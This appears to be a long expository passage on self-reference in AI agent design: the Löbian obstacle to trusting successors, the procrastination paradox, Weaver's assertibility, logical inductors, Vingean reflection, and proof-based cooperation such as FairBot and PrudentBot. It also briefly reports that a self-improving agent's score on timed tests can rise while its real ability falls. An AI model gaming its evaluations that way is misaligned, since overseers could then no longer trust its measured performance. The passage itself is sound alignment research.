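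The critique is right that the cases differ, because a slightly different past is logically possible, unlike a different sum for 6288 + 1048. But CDT has its own problem with counterfactuals. If deterministic laws and the initial state of the universe together determine what you do, then either the laws or the initial state would have been different had you acted otherwise. Schwarz notes that many philosophers think accepting either option creates problems for CDT. In 2023 Dmitri Gallow proposed a theory meant to avoid both, but Schwarz, who accepts CDT, is not convinced.

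## Trusting one's own later reasoning, and the procrastination paradox

An agent that runs for a long time depends on choices it hasn't made yet. A program that opens the gates of a dam today relies on its own later decisions to close them. If it can rewrite itself or build a replacement, it also relies on a program that doesn't exist yet. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent theory can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so an agent that acts only on proof has trouble justifying this reliance, even if its reasoning is faultless.

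This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff encountered it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) while studying "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, including in their goals, so that the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

### Approving an equal

Suppose the program at the dam may carry out an act only after proving in PA that the dam will hold if it does. It considers handing over to a faster successor with the same rule and the same axioms. Handing over is itself an act, so the program first has to prove that the dam will hold if it hands over. The natural argument is:

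1. The successor will do an act *b* only if PA proves "If the successor does *b*, the dam will hold". The program can read this off the successor's code.
2. So whatever the successor does, PA proves that the dam will hold if the successor does it.
3. Whatever PA proves is true, so the dam will hold.

PA can't prove line 3. The line needs □φ → φ, where φ is "If the successor does *b*, the dam will hold", and by Löb's theorem PA proves □φ → φ only if it already proves φ for that *b*. The program would have to check every act the successor might take in advance, which would leave little point in building the successor.

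Keeping the old program doesn't avoid the problem, because the program that runs tomorrow is also a successor with the same rule and axioms. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that can't rely even on its own work. It may act once it has proved a sentence A₀, and it finds a short proof that A₀ has a proof. But the proof of A₀ itself is too long for the machine ever to write out, so it never acts. In another case, the machine builds an assistant that proves theorems for it. When the assistant reports a proof of A₀, the report establishes only that A₀ is provable, so the machine has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it has already established that the check will succeed.

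People rely on their later judgment all the time without proving anything about it, but they rarely change how they think in ways they can't undo. A program that rewrote itself a billion times, with a one-in-a-million chance of a serious mistake each time, would make about a thousand serious mistakes on average. That is a reason to want something as reliable as proof, though a proof about a physical system is only as reliable as its assumptions about the physical world.

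### Successors with weaker theories

One theory "trusts" another if it proves every instance of "If the other theory proves φ, then φ". PA doesn't trust itself, but a stronger theory can trust PA. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be T₀ plus every instance of "If T₀ proves φ, then φ", let T₂ be T₁ plus every instance of "If T₁ proves φ, then φ", and so on. If PA is sound, so are all these theories.

An agent that reasons in T₅ can use the argument about the dam to approve a successor that reasons in T₄, which can approve one that reasons in T₃. After five handovers, the agent in charge reasons in PA and can't use this argument to approve any successor.

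A higher starting number allows more handovers, but the series must still end. This remains true if the numbering continues past all the finite numbers, because every descending series of these extended numbers, called ordinals, is finite. For example, let T_ω combine all the theories Tₙ. An agent with T_ω can approve a successor with T₁₀₀₀, or with any other Tₙ, so it can put off deciding how many handovers there will be. But the number it picks limits how many can follow.

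Each successor also has weaker mathematics than the agent that built it. It may be faster and know more about dams, but it can't prove some theorems that its builder could, which is odd for a program that is supposed to be improving itself.

### The procrastination paradox

To keep trust from running out, a designer might use an endless series of theories U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, each of which trusts the next. No theory in the series has to trust itself, so Löb's theorem doesn't immediately rule this out. If standard set theory is consistent, then so is the series in which Uₙ consists of PA plus every instance of "If none of the first *n* proofs in set theory ends in a contradiction, and Uₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ". Uₙ can check those *n* proofs and confirm that none ends in a contradiction, so it trusts Uₙ₊₁.

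Now suppose there is a button that somebody has to press once, on any day. Each day has its own agent, and the agent on day *n* reasons in Uₙ. It leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and otherwise it presses the button. On day *n*, the agent can reason as follows:

1. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or leave it.
2. If it presses the button, a later agent than me has pressed it.
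3. If it leaves the button, it has proved in Uₙ₊₁ that an agent after it will press it. My theory trusts Uₙ₊₁, so an agent after it will.
4. Either way a later agent will press the button, so I can leave it.

The same proof is available every day, so no agent ever presses the button. Each agent has proved that a later one will press it, and all these theorems are false.

The argument needs only that each theory trusts the next and can describe the series, so all the theories in any such endless series are unsound, though they needn't be inconsistent. For any given day, U₀ can prove that the agent doesn't press the button, but it also proves that some agent does. U₀ is therefore ω-inconsistent, a fault it shares with the 2013 probability logic.

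The reasoning in line 3 doesn't cause this problem if the chain of trust ends, as it does with descending theories. If the first agent uses T₅ and each later agent uses the next theory down, the agent that uses PA can't complete line 3, so it presses the button, five days late.

The paradox also requires agents that don't care when the job gets done. If the button has a small chance of breaking each day, an agent that maximises expected utility should press it at once. But some jobs improve with another day's preparation, which gives the agent a reason to wait every day. The false proof then removes its only reason to stop.

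In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) found both failures in one formal model of an agent that is part of its environment. Naive approaches either give the agent too little trust in its successors, which keeps it from justifying even obviously safe rewrites (the Löbian obstacle), or too much, which lets it put off an important task forever (the procrastination paradox).

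### Proofs for an unspecified number of days

MIRI researchers proposed a way to approve equally strong successors without this unsoundness. They called it parametric polymorphism, after a programming technique in which one piece of code works for every type of data. In their method, one proof works for every value of a number κ.

The theory adds a symbol κ to PA, which stands for an unspecified natural number, and every instance of this axiom:

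If κ > 0 and this theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

The theory trusts its own theorems about κ only after lowering κ by one. If PA is sound, this theory is sound for every value of κ. When κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially because their condition is false, so every theorem is true of 0. When κ is 1, the axioms require only that the theorems are true of 0, which we have just shown, so every theorem is also true of 1. The same argument then applies to 2, 3 and so on.

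The program at the dam now has to prove that if it does an act, the dam will hold for at least κ days. It can approve a successor with exactly the same theory and rule:

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ is above 0, the dam will hold today, which the program checks directly.
3. Tomorrow the successor will do an act only if the theory proves that the dam will then hold for κ days. By the new axiom, it will hold for at least κ − 1 days.
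4. Today and those κ − 1 days make κ days.

The successor can approve its own successor by the same argument. Since the theorem is true for every value of κ, the dam will in fact hold for any number of days.

The procrastination paradox doesn't arise here. Suppose tomorrow's agent leaves the button unpressed because it has proved "If κ > 0, a later agent will press it". Today's agent has to lower κ by one before using this theorem, so it can conclude only "If κ > 1, a later agent will press it". Each postponement makes the condition harder to meet, and the agents can't all rely on the same theorem.

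One drawback is that a designer has to restate the goal so that it can hold for κ days. This is easy for "The dam never breaks" but not for "Someone presses the button eventually", because pressing it within κ days is impossible when κ is 0. Trust in ordinary theorems is also conditional. If an assistant with this theory proves A₀, the machine that built it can conclude only that A₀ is true if κ is above 0.

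### Weaver's assertible sentences

Weaver considers a simpler remedy for the machine with the assistant. The designer could let the machine act on a proof that A₀ is provable, as well as on a proof of A₀. This solves the case of the assistant and the case of the astronomically long proof, but he describes two others where it isn't enough.

In one case, the machine proves "Either A₀ is true, or A₀ is provable". Either alternative should allow it to act, but it may be unable to prove either one on its own. In the other case, the machine may act if every number has some property. It proves that each number provably has the property, but it still may not be able to prove that every number has it. For example, let the property be "is not the code of a PA proof that 0 = 1". PA can prove that every instance has a proof. If a number doesn't code such a proof, PA can check this, and if it does, PA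 is inconsistent and proves everything. But the general statement is that PA is consistent, and PA can't prove that.

The designer also can't tell the machine to ignore the words "it is provable that". PA proves "If PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA is inconsistent". Without the reference to proof, this becomes "If PA is consistent, then PA is inconsistent", which is false if PA is consistent.

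Weaver's own solution adds a predicate for sentences that are assertible, meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting them. His capture principle is that if A holds, then A is assertible. Other principles relate the assertibility of statements built with "and", "or" and "every" to the assertibility of their parts. For instance, if it is assertible of each number that it has some property, then it is assertible that every number has it. He leaves out release, the converse of capture, which is that if A is assertible, then A holds. Accepting release would mean assuming that every justification is sound, including those that use release itself. He also gives up the rule that a sentence about assertibility must be either true or false.

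A further axiom makes all the theory's main axioms assertible. The theory can then go through any proof line by line and show that each line is assertible, so it proves that all its theorems are assertible. This handles both difficult cases:

- If A₀ is true, it is assertible by capture. If A₀ is provable, it is assertible because all theorems are. So A₀ is assertible either way.
- If every instance of a general statement is provable, every instance is assertible, and so is the general statement.

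The theory even proves that its own consistency is assertible.

The liar sentence doesn't produce a contradiction in this theory. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L held, it would be assertible by capture, so it would be false. This proves not-L. With release, not-L would imply that L is not assertible, which is equivalent to L, a contradiction. The theory doesn't have release, so the argument stops at not-L.

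Weaver proves that if the arithmetic he starts from is sound, his theory never proves a false sentence of arithmetic. It also never proves that a false sentence is assertible, or that it is assertible that the sentence is assertible, and so on. So the machine can safely act once it has proved that A₀ is assertible. The procrastination paradox can't arise, because if no agent ever pressed the button, "A later agent will press the button" would be false, and the theory couldn't prove it assertible.

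The machine still never infers A₀ from "A₀ is assertible". Its designer has to write that step into the rules for acting, and has to be confident from outside the system that the arithmetic is sound. An endless series of successors also still seems difficult. Suppose a successor acts when it proves that its act is assertibly safe. Its builder can prove only that it is assertible that the act is assertibly safe. An agent that accepts five such layers could approve a successor that accepts four, but the number would again fall with each successor. Accepting any number of layers doesn't obviously help, because the builder may not know how many the successor will use.

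### Trust in later probabilities

An agent that acts on high probabilities doesn't need a proof that its successor is right. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he didn't use this to prove that any agent would approve its successors.

The 2013 reflection principle gives an agent almost exact knowledge of its own probabilities, but an agent that satisfies the principle has to give probability 0 to the general claim that it does. An agent that approves a successor of the same design would want to believe that kind of claim about the successor. Using probabilities doesn't by itself prevent procrastination either. If the rule is that each agent adopts whatever probability it expects the next agent to have, an endless series of agents can satisfy it by all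 being certain that a later one will press the button, even if none of them ever does.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor, the market in mathematical sentences, comes to trust its later prices. Suppose that on day 100 an inductor estimates a sentence's value on the condition that its price on day 1,000 is above 70 cents. Roughly, the estimate should be at least 70 cents. The inductor can therefore rely on the result of 900 more days of calculation without knowing what it will be. This too holds only in the limit, so it guarantees nothing about day 100.

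Self-reference again requires a gradual threshold. The sentence "The price of this sentence on day 1,000 is below 50 cents" is false if its price on that day is 50 cents or more, so on that condition it is worth nothing today. To avoid this problem, the theorem gives each possible later price a weight, which might rise gradually from zero at 50 cents to full weight at 51 cents. The actual price of such a sentence is very close to 50 cents, so the cases that would break the rule have almost no weight.

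This kind of trust doesn't rule out procrastination. Suppose each day's agent leaves the button unpressed as long as the sentence "An agent will press the button after today" costs more than 99 cents. If the price is 99.5 cents every day, today's price agrees with all the later ones, and nobody presses the button. A trader could bet against the sentence, but the bet would never pay off, because that would require a proof that nobody presses the button, and such a proof would push the price towards zero and make an agent press it. A logical inductor's trust in later prices is therefore not enough to prevent procrastination, though this doesn't show that it would procrastinate.

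### Successors whose acts nobody can foresee

Someone who writes a chess program that plays better than she does can't predict its moves, because if she could, she would play as well as it does. But she can still have good reasons to expect it to win. Vingean reflection is this kind of reasoning about one's own successors. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that people couldn't foresee what a much more intelligent mind would do. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions even if they are far more intelligent than it is.

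Demski and colleagues try to answer this for agents that maximise expected utility. In their terms, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version, given the chance. They prove several results about updateless agents, all presented as sketches.

The simplest result concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, in a world that responds only to what the agent outwardly does and not to how it reasons. For every policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another produces the same behavior without any rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one large calculation has already settled everything the agent will ever do, leaving no later reasoning for it to trust.

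An agent that chooses one act at a time leaves later decisions open, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button, tells it which round it is in, and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If in each round it expects to press red in the other, it does best to press red, and it ends up with $5. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself, so the theorem must assume that these failures don't occur. In a first version, Demski and colleagues assume that the agent judges the acts of any better policy to be at least as good as the agent's own acts. They call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

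Their best version comes closer to Vingean reflection. The agent knows the rule its later version will use to choose an act, but needn't know which act it will choose. If each modification changes only one response to one observation, and some further assumptions about coordination and fairness hold, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

The most important assumption is that the agent expects a later choice made by maximising to be at least as good as the best option it can evaluate now. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and they admit that it almost violates the requirement that a builder needn't foresee its successor's actions. These agents avoid Löb's theorem partly because they start with very accurate expectations about the quality of their own choices.

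A more realistic agent would have limited computing time and might reason with a logical inductor. This creates a new problem for an updateless agent, because it chooses policies using its early beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The agent has to know when to rely on its later beliefs instead.

Demski and colleagues illustrate the question with counterfactual mugging, a problem in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $100, but only if it would have paid on heads. An updateless agent pays, because this policy gains $45 on average. Now let the coin have an unknown bias, and let the agent watch some practice tosses first. There are two versions:

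- The predictor considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw. The agent should then use this evidence, and pay if it thinks the probability of heads is below 10/11.
- The predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen. The agent should then pay whatever it saw.

So the agent should rely on its later beliefs when the predictor takes the same evidence into account. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own calculations the same way. They don't yet know how to do this, partly because it isn't clear what counts as an observation when beliefs change through thinking alone.

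### Tests in place of proofs

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful, seems to face the Löbian obstacle whenever the value of a change depends on later changes. The new version will accept those later changes based on its own proofs, which the old version would have to trust in advance.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that designers of recent self-improving systems based on language models have replaced such proofs with statistical tests. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite the code that directs its language model, but relies on external benchmarks to test whether a new version is better. The Red Queen Gödel Machine develops its evaluators together with the agents they evaluate.

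Testing avoids the Löbian obstacle because nobody has to prove anything about how the successor reasons. But a test covers only what the successor does during the test. The question at the dam was about everything the successor would ever do, including which successors it would approve. The Huxley Gödel Machine comes closest to answering that question, because it estimates how well all of a version's descendants will perform. However, an estimate from a limited search can't rule out a rare disaster many generations later, and Moser and colleagues showed that an agent's score on timed tests can rise while the number of tasks it can solve falls.

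So far, failing to improve seems to be a bigger problem for these systems than trusting their successors too much. According to Zhang and colleagues, the gains from having a model criticise and revise its own answers level off after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their mistakes and sometimes make their answers worse.

Zhang and colleagues think the missing ability is introspection, meaning that a system can simulate its own operation and the changes it is considering. They use Kleene's recursion theorem to construct a program that does this, and prove that it is in a certain sense equivalent to a Gödel machine, so Schmidhuber's optimality guarantee also applies to it. A program with access to its own code can find out what its successor will compute, if it has time to run the simulation. But this access doesn't give it a proof that its successor's theorems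 are true, so a program that requires such a proof still faces the Löbian obstacle.

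## Programs that reason about each other

So far, Löb's theorem has led to spurious proofs, kept an agent from crossing the troll's bridge and stopped a program from trusting its successor. But it also lets two selfish programs cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, if each can read the other's code. The payoffs are again 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

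The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games of this kind in 2004. Two people each submit a program, and each program reads the other before it chooses. The programs form a program equilibrium if neither person could have gained by submitting a different one. For example, suppose both people submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Both programs cooperate, and each person gets 2. If either person had submitted a different program, the other's program would have defected and that person would have got at most 1, so the two copies are in equilibrium.

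This kind of cooperation breaks easily. Critch points out that an extra comment in one program's code is enough to make both defect. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues report in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that J. V. Howard and R. P. McAfee had each invented the program before Tennenholtz. Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a mathematical formula, so the two programs would defect against each other.

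### Prediction without simulation

It would be better to judge an opponent by what it does than by how its code is written. A program could run its opponent and copy the result, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. To prevent this, each program can cooperate immediately with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulate. The chain of simulations then ends after about 20 levels on average, when one program cooperates without simulating, and every program above it copies that answer. *Math for AI safety* reports that supporters of this method consider it more robust and less mind-bending than using proofs. Its drawback is that a program that always defects gets a payoff of 3 instead of 1 in 5% of its games.

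*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead. Its program FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft of 2012. Let A be "The first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let B be "The second cooperates with the first".

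1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates. PA can read this off the code, so it proves □A → B.
2. In the same way, PA proves □B → A.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. PA therefore proves that if "A and B" is provable, then A and B.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
6. Each FairBot finds the proof it was looking for and cooperates.

Neither program runs the other, so there is no endless simulation. Each searches for a proof about the other's code and stops at the first suitable one. That proof does not need to contain an endless series of proofs about proofs, because the proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, here roughly "If this sentence is provable, both programs cooperate", and takes only a few lines.

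Mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation, much as the truth-teller sentence could be either true or false. The programs cooperate because they try to prove cooperation. As with a spurious proof, finding the proof makes its conclusion true, but here the conclusion describes what both programs do rather than what would follow from an act that neither takes.

FairBots can cooperate even if their designers used different programming languages or different axioms. One may search for proofs in PA plus "PA is consistent" and the other in PA plus "PA is inconsistent". Both can prove whatever PA proves, and the argument that they cooperate relies on nothing more.

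### Exploiting unconditional cooperators

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Some people would call this a virtue. LaVictoire and colleagues respond with the example of a man who has a cold and wants to go out. The virus could mutate and put him in hospital, which would give it a small chance of causing an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't mutate this way. In the game's terms, the virus is cooperating with him, yet nobody thinks he should cooperate in return by infecting his friends.

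Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it finds two proofs. The first is a proof in PA that the opponent will cooperate with it. The second is a proof, in PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent", that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot needs the extra axiom to prove this about FairBot. FairBot defects against the constant defector because PA has no proof that the defector will cooperate, but PA can't prove that no such proof exists without proving its own consistency.

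PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, and defects against the unconditional cooperator. It can do this only because it also tests how its opponent treats a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that an agent of this type that considers only how the opponent treats *it* can't reach mutual cooperation with FairBot unless it also cooperates with the unconditional cooperator.

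CDT seems to recommend defecting against FairBot, as it does against a copy. But as Critch points out, no program can get 3 against FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. A designer who follows CDT could still have good reason to submit FairBot, since the choice of code affects what the opponent does.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot can't run as described because its search never ends if there is no proof. Critch's version considers only proofs of up to about *k* characters and defects if it finds none. For very small *k*, no proof fits, so two copies defect. For large *k*, the ordinary form of Löb's theorem isn't enough to show that they cooperate, because it guarantees that a proof exists but doesn't limit its length.

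Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most *k* characters", and let p(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*. Critch's bounded theorem then states, in a simple case:

If the theory proves □ₖp(*k*) → p(*k*) for all *k* at once, then it proves p(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

Let p(*k*) be "Two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate". If p(*k*) has a proof within the limit, both find it and cooperate, so the condition holds. They therefore cooperate whenever *k* is above the threshold.

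The theorem works because one general argument covers every *k*, so most of the proof has a fixed length. Applying the argument to a particular *k* requires writing *k* down, and the number of digits grows very slowly as *k* increases. Raising the limit from a thousand to a million makes the proof only slightly longer but gives the search a thousand times as much room, so the proof fits once the limit is large enough.

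Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs with different limits on proof length. Each program has to cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and has to allow longer proofs for opponents with longer code.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two such programs would do. About 95% wrongly expected the searches to run out and both programs to defect.

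Searching for a proof by checking all strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the proof's length, which seems impractical. Critch and colleagues answer that the theorem doesn't depend on the search order. If both programs try the known proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second, but this helps only if their designers foresaw what kind of opponent they would meet. *Math for AI safety* lists the size of the threshold for *k* as an open problem.

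### Payor's lemma

A lemma due to James Payor gives cooperation with less logic. It states that if a theory proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. The proof is short:

1. x → (□x → x), because a true sentence follows from anything.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by the first two of Löb's conditions.
3. □x → x, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. □(□x → x), because line 3 is a theorem.
5. x, from line 4 and the assumption.

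Let x be "Everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that if the group provably cooperates, it does cooperate. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* paraphrases this as "The group is trustworthy". By Payor's Lemma, if each member cooperates whenever it can prove that the group is trustworthy, then everyone in the group cooperates.

The proof uses neither Löb's third condition, □φ → □□φ, nor a specially built self-referring sentence. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* gives its length as about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

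In PA, this simplifies the proof but produces no new cooperation. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □x → x exactly when it proves x, so the members could just as well look for a proof of x. The lemma could matter more where Löb's theorem fails. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes that the lemma holds in every normal modal logic, including those without the third condition. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* proves a version for probabilities but does not confirm that its assumptions are reasonable.

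### Giving the benefit of the doubt

Critch and colleagues compare the length-limited FairBot, which they call DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), with a program that looks more generous. This program, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), searches for a proof that its opponent will defect, and cooperates unless it finds one within the length limit. If the proof system is sound, CUPOD never exploits its opponent, because it defects only against opponents that also defect.

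When the limit on proof length is large, two CUPODs defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default. A short enough proof that they defect would make them defect, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. Two copies of a program that defects by default, and cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, cooperate with each other.

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD with the same limit on proof length, but conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. The programs look the same except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped, so one would expect them to take opposite actions, and DUPOC can't be the one that cooperates, because nobody can exploit it. This argument is incomplete because swapping the two words in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker. A proof about one program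 might be short enough while the corresponding proof about the other is too long.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, close the gap by choosing a suitable proof system. They add two symbols to PA, one for each act, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which is which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof then gives another valid proof of exactly the same length. The names of programs need care too, since swapping two symbols wouldn't change an ordinary code number. Duclaux and colleagues build names that contain the symbols where necessary, so the swap turns the name of DUPOC into the name of CUPOD. The argument then runs as follows:

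1. Swap the two acts everywhere in a game between DUPOC and CUPOD. DUPOC becomes CUPOD, and CUPOD becomes DUPOC.
2. Each search in the new game succeeds exactly when the corresponding search in the old one did, because the swap preserves the length of proofs. So both players' acts are reversed.
3. The new game has the same two players as the old one. So if DUPOC takes some act against CUPOD, CUPOD takes the opposite act against DUPOC.
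4. If DUPOC cooperated, it would have proved that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD would be defecting. This is impossible in a sound system.
5. So DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the limit.

Both searches fail, although the statements they are trying to prove are simple and true. CUPOD searches for a proof that DUPOC defects, and DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates. Both proofs exist, because one can work through the finite searches step by step, but they are longer than the limit.

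Duclaux and colleagues checked the result in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Because of that check, the result isn't weakened by the fact that language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, but readers still have to confirm that the definitions describe the intended programs. The result also covers only a system designed for symmetry. In a version of PA that codes cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, a proof and its mirror image may differ in length. The same answer seems likely there, but this argument doesn't prove it.

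The same work shows that a program that defects if it proves "If I cooperate, the opponent defects" will defect against everyone. This corrects a claim by Critch and colleagues that the program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. The sentence is automatically true if the program defects, so a proof that it defects also proves the sentence and makes it defect. By the bounded theorem, such a proof exists once the limit is high enough. The program therefore defects because of a spurious proof, like the agent that took the $5.

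Other pairings remain unsettled because it is hard to prove that a search fails. For example, one program cooperates if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that it will defect, and otherwise defects. It must defect, because finding such a proof would make it cooperate, and the proof's conclusion would be false. Its search therefore fails, but no proof of at most *k* characters can show that it defects. More generally, nobody knows whether a theory can prove in about *n* characters that it has no contradiction of length *n*. PrudentBot depends on a question of this kind, because it has to prove that its opponent's search fails against a constant defector. According to Duclaux and colleagues, it is therefore still unknown whether a PrudentBot that uses the same limit for both searches cooperates with its own copy.

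### Ann's beliefs about Bob's beliefs

A FairBot needs to prove only one fact about its opponent, but game theorists often want a model that includes every belief the players might have about each other's beliefs. In *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (2006), Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler showed that a two-person version of the liar paradox can make such a model impossible.

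The paradox uses "assume" in a special sense. Bob assumes something if it is his strongest belief about Ann, the one from which all his other beliefs about her follow. Now consider this description:

*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

Let D be the sentence "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". The description then reduces to "Ann believes that Bob assumes D". Suppose that Ann's beliefs are consistent and that she knows what she believes.

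1. Suppose D is true. Ann knows her own beliefs, so she knows that D is true. She believes that D is what Bob assumes, so she believes that his assumption is right. She therefore doesn't believe that it is wrong, and D is false.
2. Suppose D is false. Ann knows this too. She believes that D is what Bob assumes, so she believes that his assumption is wrong. But that is D, so D is true.

One can avoid the contradiction by concluding that Ann can't be in this state of mind, but that is a problem for a model that was supposed to contain every possible state of mind.

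Such a model lists possible states for Ann and for Bob. Each of Ann's states specifies which of Bob's states she considers possible, and each of Bob's states does the same for Ann's. Bob assumes a set of Ann's states if those are exactly the ones he considers possible. A model is complete for a language if, for every non-empty set of one player's states that the language can describe, the other player has a state in which they assume that set. Brandenburger and Keisler proved that no model is complete for its own first-order language, the ordinary logical language with "not", "and", "every" and "some". They exclude only trivial models in which a player never rules anything out.

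The proof uses the paradox to find a state that the model must lack. In a complete model, D has to be true in some of Ann's states. For example, suppose Ann assumes that Bob assumes that she rules out nothing about him. She has then ruled something out, so she knows that his assumption is wrong. Since D is true in some states and the language can describe it, Bob has a state in which he assumes D. The language can also describe "Bob assumes D", so Ann has a state in which she assumes that Bob assumes D. The paradox shows that this state is impossible, so the model isn't complete.

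The result still allows two players to know each other's actual beliefs. A model can give each player a single state and let both know it. But that model leaves out every other belief they might have had, and game theorists need those alternatives to work out what a player would conclude from a surprising move. If the players can use the same language as the theorist who describes them, there is always something they can think about but can't assume.

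One way to avoid the paradox is to restrict the language, as with the liar. Brandenburger and Keisler show that some languages without a general "not" have complete models, because such a language can't express that an assumption is wrong. The standard models of probabilistic beliefs avoid the paradox in a similar way. In 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir built a model that contains every coherent series of beliefs about the game, about the other player's beliefs about the game, and so on. Their model is complete only for certain mathematically well-behaved sets of states, and the theorem implies that these can't include every set that the players could describe in first-order logic.
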